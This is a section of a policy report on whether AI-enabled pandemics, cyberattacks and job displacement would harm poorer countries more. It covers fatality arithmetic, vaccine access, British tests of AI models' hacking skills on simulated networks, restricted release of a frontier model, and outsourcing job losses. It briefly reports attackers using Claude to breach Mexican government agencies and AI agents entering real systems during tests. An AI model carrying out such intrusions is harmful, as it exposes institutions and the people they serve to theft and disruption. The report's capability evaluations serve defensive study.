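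This evidence makes it likely that infected people in many middle-income countries faced a higher risk of death than infected people of the same age in rich countries. The question is still open for the poorest countries, which most often lack the reliable death records needed for the comparison. Later data don't settle it. *Global trends in COVID-19 incidence and case fatality rates (2019–2023)* reports that deaths per confirmed case fell notably in high-income countries and stayed high in many low-income ones, but a country that tests only its sickest patients will have a high ratio even if it treats them well.

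### What a young population is worth

Age could have such a large effect because the danger of COVID-19 rose steeply with age. In the analysis of 190 countries, the virus killed about 1 in 36,000 infected ten-year-olds, 1 in 1,700 thirty-year-olds and 1 in 35 seventy-year-olds. *Estimating the COVID-19 infection fatality ratio accounting for seroreversion using statistical modelling* (Brazeau, Verity and colleagues, 2022) applied the same age-specific rates to typical populations at different income levels. In its estimates from October 2020, differences in age alone gave a fatality rate of 0.23% in a low-income country and 1.15% in a high-income one.

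An example with two invented countries shows where the difference comes from. Each has 100,000 people, and the virus infects all of them. The example applies the published death rates for ages 10, 30, 50, 70 and 85 to everyone in the corresponding age groups.

| Age group | Death rate | People, young country | Deaths, young country | People, old country | Deaths, old country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
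| Under 20 | 0.0028% | 50,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 1 |
| 20–39 | 0.0573% | 30,000 | 17 | 25,000 | 14 |
| 40–59 | 0.4278% | 15,000 | 64 | 28,000 | 120 |
| 60–79 | 2.8851% | 4,500 | 130 | 22,000 | 635 |
| 80 and over | 12.9717% | 500 | 65 | 5,000 | 649 |
| Total | | 100,000 | about 280 | 100,000 | about 1,420 |

The old country loses five times as many people, although an infected person of any age is equally likely to die in both. Two corrections together make the gap much smaller, but the young country still loses fewer people. If worse care doubles the death rate at every age in the young country, as the findings of Levin and colleagues suggest, its deaths rise to about 560. If the old country protects its over-60s so that only half of them catch the virus, its deaths fall to about 780.

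Suppose that a different pathogen kills 2% of the people it infects at every age. If everyone catches it, 2,000 people die in each country. That is about seven times the young country's COVID-19 deaths in the table and 1.4 times the old country's. If worse care again doubles the death rate in the young country, 4,000 people die there and the ranking reverses. The reversal depends on the disease being treatable. If hospitals could do nothing for patients, rich countries would lose the advantage of better care, and the ranking would depend on who could slow the spread and who got a vaccine first.

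The influenza pandemic of 1918 was close to this second case, because it killed many young adults. Christopher Murray and colleagues estimated in 2006, from surviving death registers, that it killed about 0.2% of the population in Denmark and 4.4% in India, and that income explained a large part of the differences between countries. They calculated that a similar pandemic in 2004 would have killed about 62 million people, 96% of them in developing countries. That total may well be too high, because they applied death rates from a time before antibiotics and intensive care. The estimate still shows that having a young population does not protect a country from some pandemics.

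No one knows which case an AI-assisted pandemic would resemble. Many infectious diseases are mildest in school-age children and more dangerous for infants and old people, so it is reasonable to start by assuming that a young population would give a country some protection. But a government would be taking a risk by relying on that protection, because a deliberately released pathogen might not behave like COVID-19.

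If someone released a pathogen in several places at once, no country would have extra time to learn from doctors elsewhere. During the COVID-19 pandemic, places that the virus reached late could use what doctors in Italy and New York had learned. Across the 190 countries, the median fatality rate fell by about a third between April 2020 and January 2021, probably in part because doctors learned to treat the disease.

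### What preparedness scores can predict

Claims that poorer countries are less prepared for a pandemic often rest on the Global Health Security Index. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published it with the Economist Intelligence Unit in October 2019, a few months before the Covid-19 pandemic. It gives each of 195 countries a score out of 100 for its capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and for related factors such as its health system.

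*A Framework for Improving Policy Priorities in Managing COVID-19 Challenges*, from the first year of the pandemic, uses the index in a typical way. More than 70% of developing countries scored below 40, which put them among the "least prepared". The paper supports this with figures on staff and equipment, such as Malawi's 25 critical care beds for 19 million people.

The United States and the United Kingdom had the two highest scores on the index in 2019, but later had some of the highest death tolls among rich countries. Many African countries with low scores reported few deaths. Critics concluded that the index had failed its first real test. Its defenders replied that it measures a country's resources, and that no such score can predict whether political leaders will use them well.

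The Global Health Security Index can also be defended on statistical grounds. The early comparisons used reported deaths, which made countries that counted deaths properly look worse, and they did not adjust for age. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality* (Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, 2023) corrected for both problems and found that countries with higher scores had lost fewer people than expected given the age of their populations.

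That supports the argument from exposure in one respect, because adjusting for age roughly shows how countries would compare if a pathogen killed all ages alike and young populations gave no protection. But the study cannot show that capacity caused the better results, since countries with high scores are also richer and got vaccines earlier. Spain and Portugal had good hospitals but did not have low fatality rates before there were vaccines.

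A low score is therefore weak evidence on its own. Malawi's shortage of critical care beds is a good reason to expect more deaths among patients who need intensive care, but it can't show that Malawi would lose a larger share of its people than Italy. That also depends on who falls ill and how many patients intensive care can save.

### Vaccines and the Pandemic Agreement

During COVID-19, the gap between rich and poor countries was clearest in access to vaccines. At the start of 2022, about a year after mass vaccination began, roughly three in four people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries, according to Our World in Data. *Estimates of the Global Burden of COVID-19* found that governments of low-income countries devoted a larger share of their health budgets to the pandemic than richer governments did. Their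 budgets were so small, however, that they still spent far less per person.

People died because of the delay. In 2022, Oliver Watson and colleagues modelled the pandemic to estimate the effect of vaccines in their first year. They concluded that vaccination would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if each had met the target of vaccinating a fifth of its people by the end of 2021.

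During the COVID-19 pandemic, the young populations of poorer countries limited the damage from late vaccines. The same delay would be much deadlier with a pathogen that killed people of all ages at the same rate. Suppose a vaccine reached a rich country when half its people had caught the disease, and a poor country only after everyone had. Even with equally good hospitals, the poor country would lose twice as large a share of its people.

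The WHO Pandemic Agreement is the main international attempt to shorten that delay. The World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states meet, adopted it in May 2025 after more than three years of negotiation. Under its central bargain, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, and participating manufacturers would make vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO in return. In a pandemic emergency, manufacturers would aim to provide 20% of what they produce, donating at least half of that and selling the rest at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute these supplies according to health risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

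Negotiators could not agree on the details of this exchange, so the Assembly left them to an annex and asked for a text in time for its May 2026 meeting. The agreement's value to poorer countries depends on this annex, which has to specify on what terms companies get the samples and what they owe for them. Governments cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 of them have ratified it.

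Even a complete agreement would close only part of the gap. Low-income countries have less than a tenth of the world's population, so a fifth of production could help them a great deal if they were supplied first. If it were shared among all developing countries, where about four-fifths of the world's people live, most of them would still depend on what they could buy or make themselves. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, announced in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO and took no part in the final negotiations.

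## Would AI-enabled cyberattacks do more damage in poorer countries?

A cyberattack, unlike a pandemic, can damage only what depends on computers, so the poorest countries have less to lose at first. The countries most likely to suffer more than rich ones are those that now run payments, taxes and identity checks on a few shared systems but have few specialists to defend or repair them. Even in those countries, the best-known attacks so far have done much less damage than a catastrophe would.

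### How AI changes attack and defence

Many cyberattacks depend on a flaw in software. A "zero-day" is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, so they have had no days to fix it. AI can cut the time it takes to find one and write code to exploit it from days to a few minutes, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026).

When AI makes software flaws easier to find, it helps whoever looks first, and sometimes that is the defender. Google's AI tool Big Sleep found flaws in SQLite, a free database program that almost every phone and computer contains. Once SQLite's developers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the new version benefits, in Malawi as much as in Norway.

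Attackers can search too, and AI lets people with less skill join them. The World Bank describes hackers who used widely available AI tools to breach 600 firewalls across dozens of countries. Another group used Anthropic's Claude against Mexican government agencies in December 2025 and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. A third group used Claude against about 30 large companies and agencies but got into only a few. Intrusions can also happen without a human attacker, as when AI agents entered real systems during tests in 2026.

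When a software maker publishes a fix, it also reveals that older versions have a weakness, so every organisation using them has to install the fix before someone attacks. ASPI's *An AI-found flaw knocks Australian sites offline* (2026) describes how Australia had to do this in October 2026, after two critical flaws were found in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites. Operators took government and education sites offline while they installed the fixes, and the New South Wales government said none of its agencies had reported a breach. This response needs somebody who reads the warning the same day, knows which sites use PHP and has the authority to close them. A ministry with one overworked technician may have nobody who can do all three.

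Governments with much larger security agencies are also worried. In June 2026, officials from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand called for urgent action against AI-assisted hacking, according to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026).

### What the British tests measured

The most detailed public measurements of AI models' computer-security skills come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI gives models computer-security tasks and measures the length of each task by the time a human expert would need. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes with an 80% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, this was 16 minutes.

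In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had since exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend. It had also almost run out of hard tasks, since only six took an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

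AISI also builds simulated company networks and tests whether a model can carry out an attack on them from start to finish. One network has about 20 machines, and the attack requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take an expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. That version also completed the attack on a second network, which no earlier model had done, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts.

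These networks were small and undefended, and the models started from inside them. AISI therefore warns that the results don't show how a model would do against a real system with active defenders. That warning probably applies more to a large American bank than to a provincial hospital in a poor country, where nobody may be watching the network at night. Even the hospital's network would be messier than a simulated one, though, and a model would first have to break in.

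Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are closed models, so their developers can refuse requests and ban users. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore roughly the time defenders have to prepare. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The best open-weight model in the comparison, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models four months older on single tasks and one almost seven months older on the simulated networks. American government testers at CAISI found a similar lag in general ability, with GLM-5.2 about level with a model released six months earlier. Neither result shows when an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview, which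 was an unusually large advance.

The prices in AISI's tests may matter more for poorer countries than the lag does. A long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Until now, many small banks and town councils in poor countries have had some protection because they were not worth a skilled criminal's time. If an attempt costs a few dollars, a criminal can make thousands. This raises the probability of attack more for poor targets than for rich ones, which skilled attackers were already pursuing.

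### What the count of response teams shows

Incident response teams are the fire brigades of computer security. They warn organisations about new flaws, trace intruders and help to restore systems.

UN News' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) attributes Gill's figures of 500 teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones to the *World Development Report 2026*. The World Bank did count more than 500 teams in high-income countries, but the six are low-income countries with a team in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a global association. A country could have several member teams, or one that has never joined. The numbers seem to come originally from *Digital First Responders* (de Salins and Collett, 2024), a World Bank guide written with people from FIRST.

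The rates below assume a world population of 8.2 billion, with 16% in high-income countries and 9% in low-income ones.

| | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| What the World Bank counted | Teams | Countries with a team in FIRST |
| Number | More than 500 | 6 |
| People | About 1.3 billion | About 740 million |
| Number per 100 million people | At least 38 | About 0.8 |

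If each of the six countries has one member team, the gap is nearly fifty to one. But this exaggerates the difference in public protection, because many of the teams in FIRST belong to companies. *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google, Airbus and Samsung all have one, and a team that guards Airbus doesn't protect a German hospital. The share of countries with a working team is a better guide. World Bank experts say only 20% of low-income countries have one, according to Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience*. That would be about five of the two dozen or so low-income countries, which is close to the count of six.

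The comparison leaves out middle-income countries, where most people in the developing world live. FIRST had 820 member teams in January 2026. If the 500 teams in high-income countries were all members, at most about 320 members were elsewhere, or roughly five for every 100 million people in middle-income countries. That is far below the rate in rich countries but several times the rate in the poorest ones.

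Cybersecurity spending shows a similar gap in dollars per person, but not always as a share of income. MEA Tech Watch, a trade site, reports that spending is about $1 per person in India and Mexico and $30 in the United States and Canada. India's income per person is also roughly a thirtieth of the American level, so it spends about the same share of its income as the United States does. Mexico, which is several times richer than India, spends a much smaller share. Spending the same share of income does not give India equal protection, however, because it runs much of the same software as the United States and faces many of the same attackers.

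Countries can improve on this fairly quickly. Ghana set up a national team and a cybersecurity authority between 2014 and 2023, and people have used its cybercrime reporting contact point more than 50,000 times, according to the World Bank (2025). Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic have also set up national teams with World Bank support (World Bank, *Trust by Design*, 2026). A new team may still have only a handful of staff.

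### Costa Rica in 2022 and Bangladesh in 2016

Costa Rica already had a national response team when a criminal gang called Conti attacked its government in April 2022. The gang used ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays. It struck the finance ministry first and then other public bodies, and raised its demand from $10 million to $20 million. The government refused to pay. Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he became president.

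With the customs system down, importers and exporters returned to paper forms, and goods piled up at the ports. The tax system came back online in mid-June and the customs system later that month, about two months after the attack. By then a second gang had attacked the public health service, whose staff shut down its digital records to contain the damage. Tens of thousands of patients missed appointments, and the service took months to restore its systems fully.

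Estimates at the time put the cost to businesses at about $30 million a day. At that rate, the total would have reached around $2 billion by the time the customs system came back, or 3% of Costa Rica's yearly output of about $69 billion. The real loss was probably a good deal smaller, because many sales were delayed rather than lost and paper forms got some trade moving again. The economy still grew by more than 4% that year. The World Bank describes the losses to output as substantial.

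Poverty does not easily explain Costa Rica's slow recovery. The country was upper-middle-income in 2022 and has since joined the high-income group. Conti had also attacked the health service of Ireland, one of the richest countries in the world, in May 2021. The service needed about four months to restore nearly all of its systems, even though the gang handed over the decryption key for free. The attack on Costa Rica did more damage across the state, since it also stopped taxes and trade. That may be partly because a small government has fewer separate systems, and partly because the attackers targeted so many of them.

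The theft from Bangladesh's central bank was a very different kind of attack. In February 2016 hackers inside the bank's network sent 35 false payment orders, worth $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept part of its reserves. The orders went through SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The Federal Reserve carried out five of them, worth $101 million, and held back the rest. Of the $101 million, $20 million went to Sri Lanka and was recovered because someone noticed a spelling mistake. The other $81 million went to the Philippines, where most of it disappeared through casinos. American prosecutors later blamed hackers working for North Korea.

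Bangladesh recovered about $15 million of the stolen $81 million fairly soon and was still pursuing the rest in court nearly a decade later. The country's payments never stopped, so the attack did little immediate harm to the economy. The $81 million was about 0.03% of a year's output and 0.3% of foreign reserves. If every order had gone through, Bangladesh would have lost more than 3% of its reserves in a weekend, which a country with a weaker currency might have struggled to absorb.

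Bangladesh's economy was not very digital in 2016, and most Bangladeshis had never used online banking. But the hackers needed only one connection between a badly defended bank and a very large account. Police investigators told reporters that the bank had no firewall and used second-hand network switches that cost about $10. The case shows that a country can have a lot of money exposed to attack without having many computers. It supports the claim about weak defences more than the claim about catastrophe.

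Neither attack would count as severe under the threshold that Ireri and colleagues propose for AI risks in Africa, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or a loss of 5% of a country's output. For Costa Rica, 5% of output would have been about $3.5 billion. AI companies set their thresholds at hundreds of billions of dollars, so an attack could wipe out a whole year of Costa Rica's output and still fall short. A threshold in dollars will exclude disasters in small and poor countries, which gives their governments a good reason to want a say in how companies define catastrophe.

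Criminals carried out both attacks without today's AI models. AI could make similar attacks more frequent, or let one group hit several countries in the same week. That could slow recovery, because the United States, Spain and private companies, which helped Costa Rica, might have to help several countries at once.

### Who received the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos Preview model to the public, because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations, most of them American, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable model. The organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, provided each met Anthropic's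 security requirements.

Anthropic did not name the countries, but the Financial Times did, citing people familiar with the matter. Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* repeats the list: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, Japan, South Korea and India. India is the only developing country among them. Adding the United States and Britain makes 16 countries, which fits "more than 15", so there may have been no others in that round. The known participants include Samsung, SWIFT, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The reports identify no Indian ministry, bank or power company, and no organisation in Africa or Latin America.

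One reason may be how Anthropic judged importance. It estimated that, for most participants, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Costa Rica has about five million people and Barbados about 300,000, so an attack on a bank or utility that serves only one of these countries could not affect nearly that many. The measure suits the goal of preventing the most total harm, but it disadvantages small countries, where an attack could reach the entire population and still affect few people by world standards.

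Countries outside Project Glasswing can still benefit from it. When a participant repairs a browser, an operating system or a piece of hospital equipment, customers everywhere can install the repair. But these repairs don't protect software that a government commissioned for its own use, such as a tax or customs system, which no participant has reason to examine. Stronger software at SWIFT would not have protected Bangladesh's central bank either, because the hackers worked from inside the bank's own network.

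Even with access to a frontier model, a government would need people to act on the flaws it found. Anthropic now regards reporting, checking and repairing flaws as the bottleneck, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*. An agency whose two engineers can repair ten flaws a month would get little use from a list of 500. *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) discusses access to frontier AI together with institutional capacity.

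Ordinary models can also be hard to get. Until September 2026, people in the Democratic Republic of Congo who tried to open Claude saw a notice that it was not available in their region (Mbaya, 2026, *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party*). Many used a virtual private network to get around the block. Criminals could do the same, but a ministry or bank that followed the rules could not, so the restriction probably hindered defenders more than attackers.

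Restricted release therefore has mixed effects on poorer countries. It delays attackers everywhere, and an open release of Mythos Preview in April would have left a country without engineers worse off. But restricted release gives defenders in rich countries a head start, and attackers who find those targets harder may turn to easier ones. For many governments, an open-weight model is the first strong tool they can run without a company's approval, but attackers get it on the same day. Ee and Kraprayoon worried in early 2025 that AI defences would be too expensive for much of Southeast Asia. At the prices in AISI's tests, the cost of the model is now a smaller obstacle than the shortage of people.

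The obvious remedy is to give trusted defenders in more countries early access and pay for the staff to use it. Anthropic intends to extend the programme to more countries over time, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. Governments could also ask for access as a group. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together. A regional response team for the Caribbean or West Africa would serve far more people than any one small state could.

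### Do less digitised economies have less to lose?

A farmer who sells maize for cash loses nothing when a bank's servers go down. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation's *The State of Cash Dependency and Digital Financial Inclusion in Africa* (2026) explains that cash is still the rational choice for many street vendors and small traders, because digital payments are not yet cheaper or more reliable for them. Only a quarter of people in Africa used mobile internet in 2023 (Anthony, Sambuli and Sharma, *Security and Trust in Africa's Digital Financial Inclusion Landscape*, 2024).

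An accident in July 2024 supports this view. A faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, grounding flights and closing hospital departments. The disruption was worst in rich countries, whose large companies were CrowdStrike's main customers. Because the update hit everyone who used the product, the harm depended largely on how widely a country used it, and poorer countries used it less.

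But a country with little digital activity overall can still depend heavily on one system. Africa leads the world in the use of mobile money, which lets people pay and save through a simple phone. In Kenya, the yearly value of mobile-money payments equals roughly half the country's output, and one company, Safaricom, handles most of them. Rich countries have more digital payments, but they usually have several card networks and banks that can stand in for one another.

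Two invented countries show how much this can matter. In the poorer one, a quarter of output depends on a single payment network. In the richer one, four-fifths depends on digital payments, divided equally among five networks. An attack stops one network in each country for a week:

*poorer country: 25% × 1/52 ≈ 0.5% of a year's output*

*richer country: 80% × 1/5 × 1/52 ≈ 0.3% of a year's output*

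The less digital country loses more. But if half of the affected trade there can switch to cash, its loss falls to about 0.24%, again less than the richer country's. A country loses some of this protection as mobile money replaces cash. A government could keep part of it by ensuring that people can pay over a rival network or offline when the main network fails.

Government services are moving onto shared systems too. In July 2023 an attack disrupted Kenya's eCitizen portal, through which people use more than 5,000 public services. Travellers had trouble getting visas and train tickets, and some people couldn't pay for electricity with mobile money. The disruption lasted days, although the attackers only flooded the system with traffic and destroyed nothing. India's digital identity scheme, Aadhaar, covers more than a billion people, many of whom use it to claim food rations or welfare payments.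 A long failure of Aadhaar would hurt the poorest most, since they have no savings to live on while they wait. Stolen fingerprint data also causes lasting trouble, because people can't change their fingerprints.

The effect of foreign cloud providers is less clear. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell more than half of the world's cloud computing, and many banks and start-ups in developing countries keep their data with them. These companies have some of the best security staff in the world, so a small bank that moves its records to one of them probably becomes harder to attack. But it then depends on a distant supplier and on the cables that lead to it. In March 2024, damage to four undersea cables off Côte d'Ivoire slowed or cut internet service in about a dozen African countries, and repairs took weeks. An attack that disabled a major cloud provider would also hit rich countries, probably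 harder at first, but they would have more influence over whose systems the provider restored first.

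## Would AI cost poorer countries more jobs and income?

In all the main estimates, AI could do or change a smaller share of jobs in poorer countries than in rich ones. Most people in the poorest countries farm, trade on a small scale or do other manual work, while today's models mostly do office work. The argument that poorer countries would still be harmed more is that a small group of the jobs at risk can earn a large part of a country's foreign currency, and that little help exists for people who lose them.

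### How many jobs AI could affect

The best-known estimates come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which said in 2024 that AI may affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries, as MyJoyOnline reports. In advanced economies, AI may make workers more productive in roughly half of the affected jobs. In the other half, it may take over key tasks, and employers may then cut pay or hire fewer people. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's head, repeated the figures of 60% and 40% in February 2026, when she compared AI's effect on the labour market to a tsunami, according to Rediff (2026).

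Economists build these estimates from tasks. They list what people in each occupation do, judge how far AI could do or speed up each task, and combine the results into a score for the occupation. National labour surveys then show how many people work in each one:

*share of jobs exposed = sum of the employment shares of all occupations whose score passes a cut-off*

The share of jobs counted as exposed depends heavily on the cut-off. The IMF set it at the median, so an occupation counts as exposed if it scores higher than half of all occupations. Its figures are therefore better for comparing countries than for estimating how many jobs AI could take over.

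The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, uses an index that measures more directly what AI can do. The index draws on nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations, a survey of 1,640 workers, expert review and ratings by AI models (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026, *Disruption without Dividend?*). It records each occupation's average score and how much scores vary across its tasks. Almost all of a data-entry clerk's tasks score high, so AI might replace the clerk. A job with a mix of high and low scores is more likely to survive, with AI doing part of the work.

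| Share of jobs exposed | High-income | Middle-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, 2024 (its own country groups) | 60% | 40% | 26% |
| ILO, 2025 | 34% | 25% upper, 20% lower | 11% |
| Gmyrek and colleagues, 2026 | about 32% | | about 15% |

The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) uses the ILO's index to estimate that AI could automate 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries and 4.5% in developing countries. It estimates that AI could assist with 18.7% of jobs in high-income countries and 16.2% in developing countries. On these figures, the share of jobs that could gain from AI is almost as large in poorer countries as in rich ones, while the share that AI could eliminate is less than a third as large.

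Even the lower figures may be too high. The usual method assumes that an accountant in Accra does the same tasks as an accountant in Warsaw. Gmyrek and colleagues checked this against skills surveys and found that workers in developing countries do substantially less analytical work, even within highly exposed occupations. AI could therefore take over fewer of their tasks, but it could also improve fewer of them.

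They also found that even in low-income countries, people in the jobs most open to automation usually have an internet connection, so employers face no technical barrier to replacing them. But many of the people AI could help have no connection. In an earlier study of Latin America and the Caribbean, Gmyrek and colleagues found that nearly half of the jobs that could benefit from AI lacked the basic digital technology to do so. They conclude that developing countries may face disruption from AI before they benefit from it.

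Hiring data so far fit the low estimates. The World Bank cites a study of online job postings in 84 economies, half of them high-income. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, postings for roles that AI could easily replace fell clearly in the high-income economies. The fall in the other economies was much smaller and could have been due to chance. But online postings miss most informal work, and the study stops in 2025.

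One reason for the difference is that fewer people in poorer countries use AI. By April 2025 nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. That is a ratio of 36 to one, while the ratio for job exposure is about three to one. Low use protects workers, but this protection disappears as people adopt the technology. It also doesn't extend to workers who serve foreign customers, because a company in New York or London decides whether to use AI for that work.

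Job exposure could also rise if AI becomes able to do physical work. Two World Bank scenarios estimate the share of jobs in developing countries that AI could affect, but they don't forecast unemployment. In the moderate scenario, the share could reach a quarter by 2035. In the advanced scenario, robots improve enough to spread AI into farming and factory work, and the share rises to more than half.

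### Why a smaller share of jobs could matter more

In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology provided only 2% of jobs between 2006 and 2019 but 19% of economic growth, according to the World Bank. AI is most capable in fields like these. Clerical work is also unusually valuable in countries with few formal jobs, because it offers regular wages and a route into better work. It helped bring women into paid employment in today's rich countries. Gmyrek and colleagues worry about a "white-collar bypass", in which AI closes this route before most people in poorer countries can take it.

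Young graduates would probably be affected first. Some countries in the Middle East and North Africa have youth unemployment above 25%, much of it among educated people. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have been building up exports of office services to employ them. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (2026), an IMF staff note, links the spread of AI skills to lower employment in occupations where AI can do the work but does little to help the workers, and calls this a problem for young people.

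A loss of export earnings could do wider damage. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz set out the theory in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), which Abungu and colleagues rely on. If machines can do the work that poorer countries now sell cheaply, buyers will pay no more for it than the machines cost. A country that sells mostly labour then earns less for the same work, and may become poorer even though the world produces more.

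Within one country, a government could in principle tax the companies that gain and compensate the workers who lose. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that this is much harder across borders. If AI profits go to a few companies in California, the Philippine government cannot tax most of those profits to compensate call-centre workers in Manila. AI technologies may also use raw materials more efficiently, which could hurt countries that export metals or oil.

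The theory predicts the direction of the effect but not the size of the loss. People in poorer countries would also gain from cheaper software, medical advice and imported goods. Whether a country loses overall depends on how much of its income comes from work that AI can do and how quickly its workers can find other work.

An example with invented prices shows how production might return to a rich country. An American bank pays $10 for a call answered at home and $4 for one answered abroad. AI resolves some calls, and people answer the rest.

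| Share of calls AI resolves | Calls left for people, out of 100 | Saving from answering these abroad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $600 |
| 60% | 40 | $240 |
| 90% | 10 | $60 |

When AI resolves 60% of calls, the foreign call centre has lost most of its work, but the bank still has a good reason to keep the rest there. Suppose that managing a distant team costs the bank $100 for every 100 calls the bank receives, including those AI resolves. Low wages give a country an advantage only in work that people still do, so the bank saves less on wages as AI resolves more calls. Once AI resolves more than about 83% of them, that saving is smaller than the management cost, and the bank moves the remaining jobs back to its own country.

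Cheaper service could also increase demand. If AI resolved 60% of calls and customers made two and a half times as many calls, the foreign call centre would have as much work as before. Demand could grow that much for software, where lower costs may lead companies to order programs they could not previously afford, but this seems less likely for complaints about bank cards.

Factories could follow a similar path, but the evidence is weaker. The FII Institute's *AI-Led Growth and Jobs in the Emerging and Developing Economies* (2026), from an organisation attached to a Saudi investment forum, says that labour-intensive manufacturing is ending as a way for poor countries to develop. The World Bank is more cautious. It agrees that better robots would make low wages less of an advantage, but it lists Viet Nam and Ethiopia among the countries whose workers are now least exposed to AI. Some factories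 are gaining from the technology. Developing countries supply at least a third of the world's exports of AI-related goods, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand.

Losing a job also does more harm where the state can do less to help. Tax revenue is about a third of output in OECD countries but below 15% in many low-income ones. Office workers and their employers are some of the easiest taxpayers to collect from, so a government could lose revenue just as more people needed help. The ILO estimated that in 2023 nearly 86% of people in high-income countries had some form of social protection, compared with fewer than 10% in low-income ones. A clerk who loses her job in Denmark has benefits and retraining, while a clerk in much of Africa has to rely on relatives who often depended on her salary.

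### The Philippine outsourcing industry

The Philippines has one of the world's largest outsourcing industries. Its workers answer calls, process insurance claims and keep accounts for foreign companies, mostly American. The World Bank estimates that the industry employs about 1.3 million people. The industry's association, IBPAP, which uses a broader count, reported 1.82 million workers and $38 billion in revenue for 2024.

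Counting jobs alone understates the industry's importance to the Philippine economy. It employs between 2.7% and 3.7% of the roughly 49 million Filipinos who have jobs. Its revenue equals roughly 8% of national output, more than double its share of jobs, and about a third of the country's exports of goods and services. It also brings in about as much foreign currency as Filipinos abroad send home.

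The World Bank reports a possible sign of what could happen. On one large freelance platform, the number of jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. If the same fall hit the whole Philippine industry, the losses would be:

*jobs: 39% × 1.82 million ≈ 710,000, or 1.4% of employment*

*revenue: 39% × $38 billion ≈ $15 billion, or about 3% of output*

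This illustration is probably pessimistic, because large outsourcing contracts run for years, while clients can drop a freelancer at short notice. Revenue also overstates what the industry adds to output, since some of it pays for imported equipment and software. But the calculation leaves out the landlords, canteens and bus drivers who depend on call-centre wages. A worker who loses such a job can claim half her insured salary in unemployment benefit for at most two months.

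Hiring has not collapsed. IBPAP expected the industry to grow to about 1.9 million workers in 2025. In India, which sells more software than call-centre work, the industry association Nasscom counted 5.8 million technology workers in the year to March 2025, a net gain of 126,000. The industry employed about 1% of India's workforce and earned more than a quarter of the country's export revenue. A few months later Tata Consultancy Services, the largest Indian company in the field, said it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff. Its chief executive attributed the cuts to a skills mismatch and denied that AI was the cause.

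New vacancies show more strain than total employment. The World Bank examined postings by 196,202 firms in South Asia. After the release of ChatGPT, firms whose jobs were highly exposed to AI cut their postings by 1.6% relative to firms with low exposure, and the effect was larger in firms with closer links to global markets. Monthly postings for the white-collar jobs that AI can most easily replace fell by about 20%. Entry-level workers in India suffered most. These results are consistent with companies keeping their staff and hiring fewer beginners, in which case total employment would show the damage only after several years.

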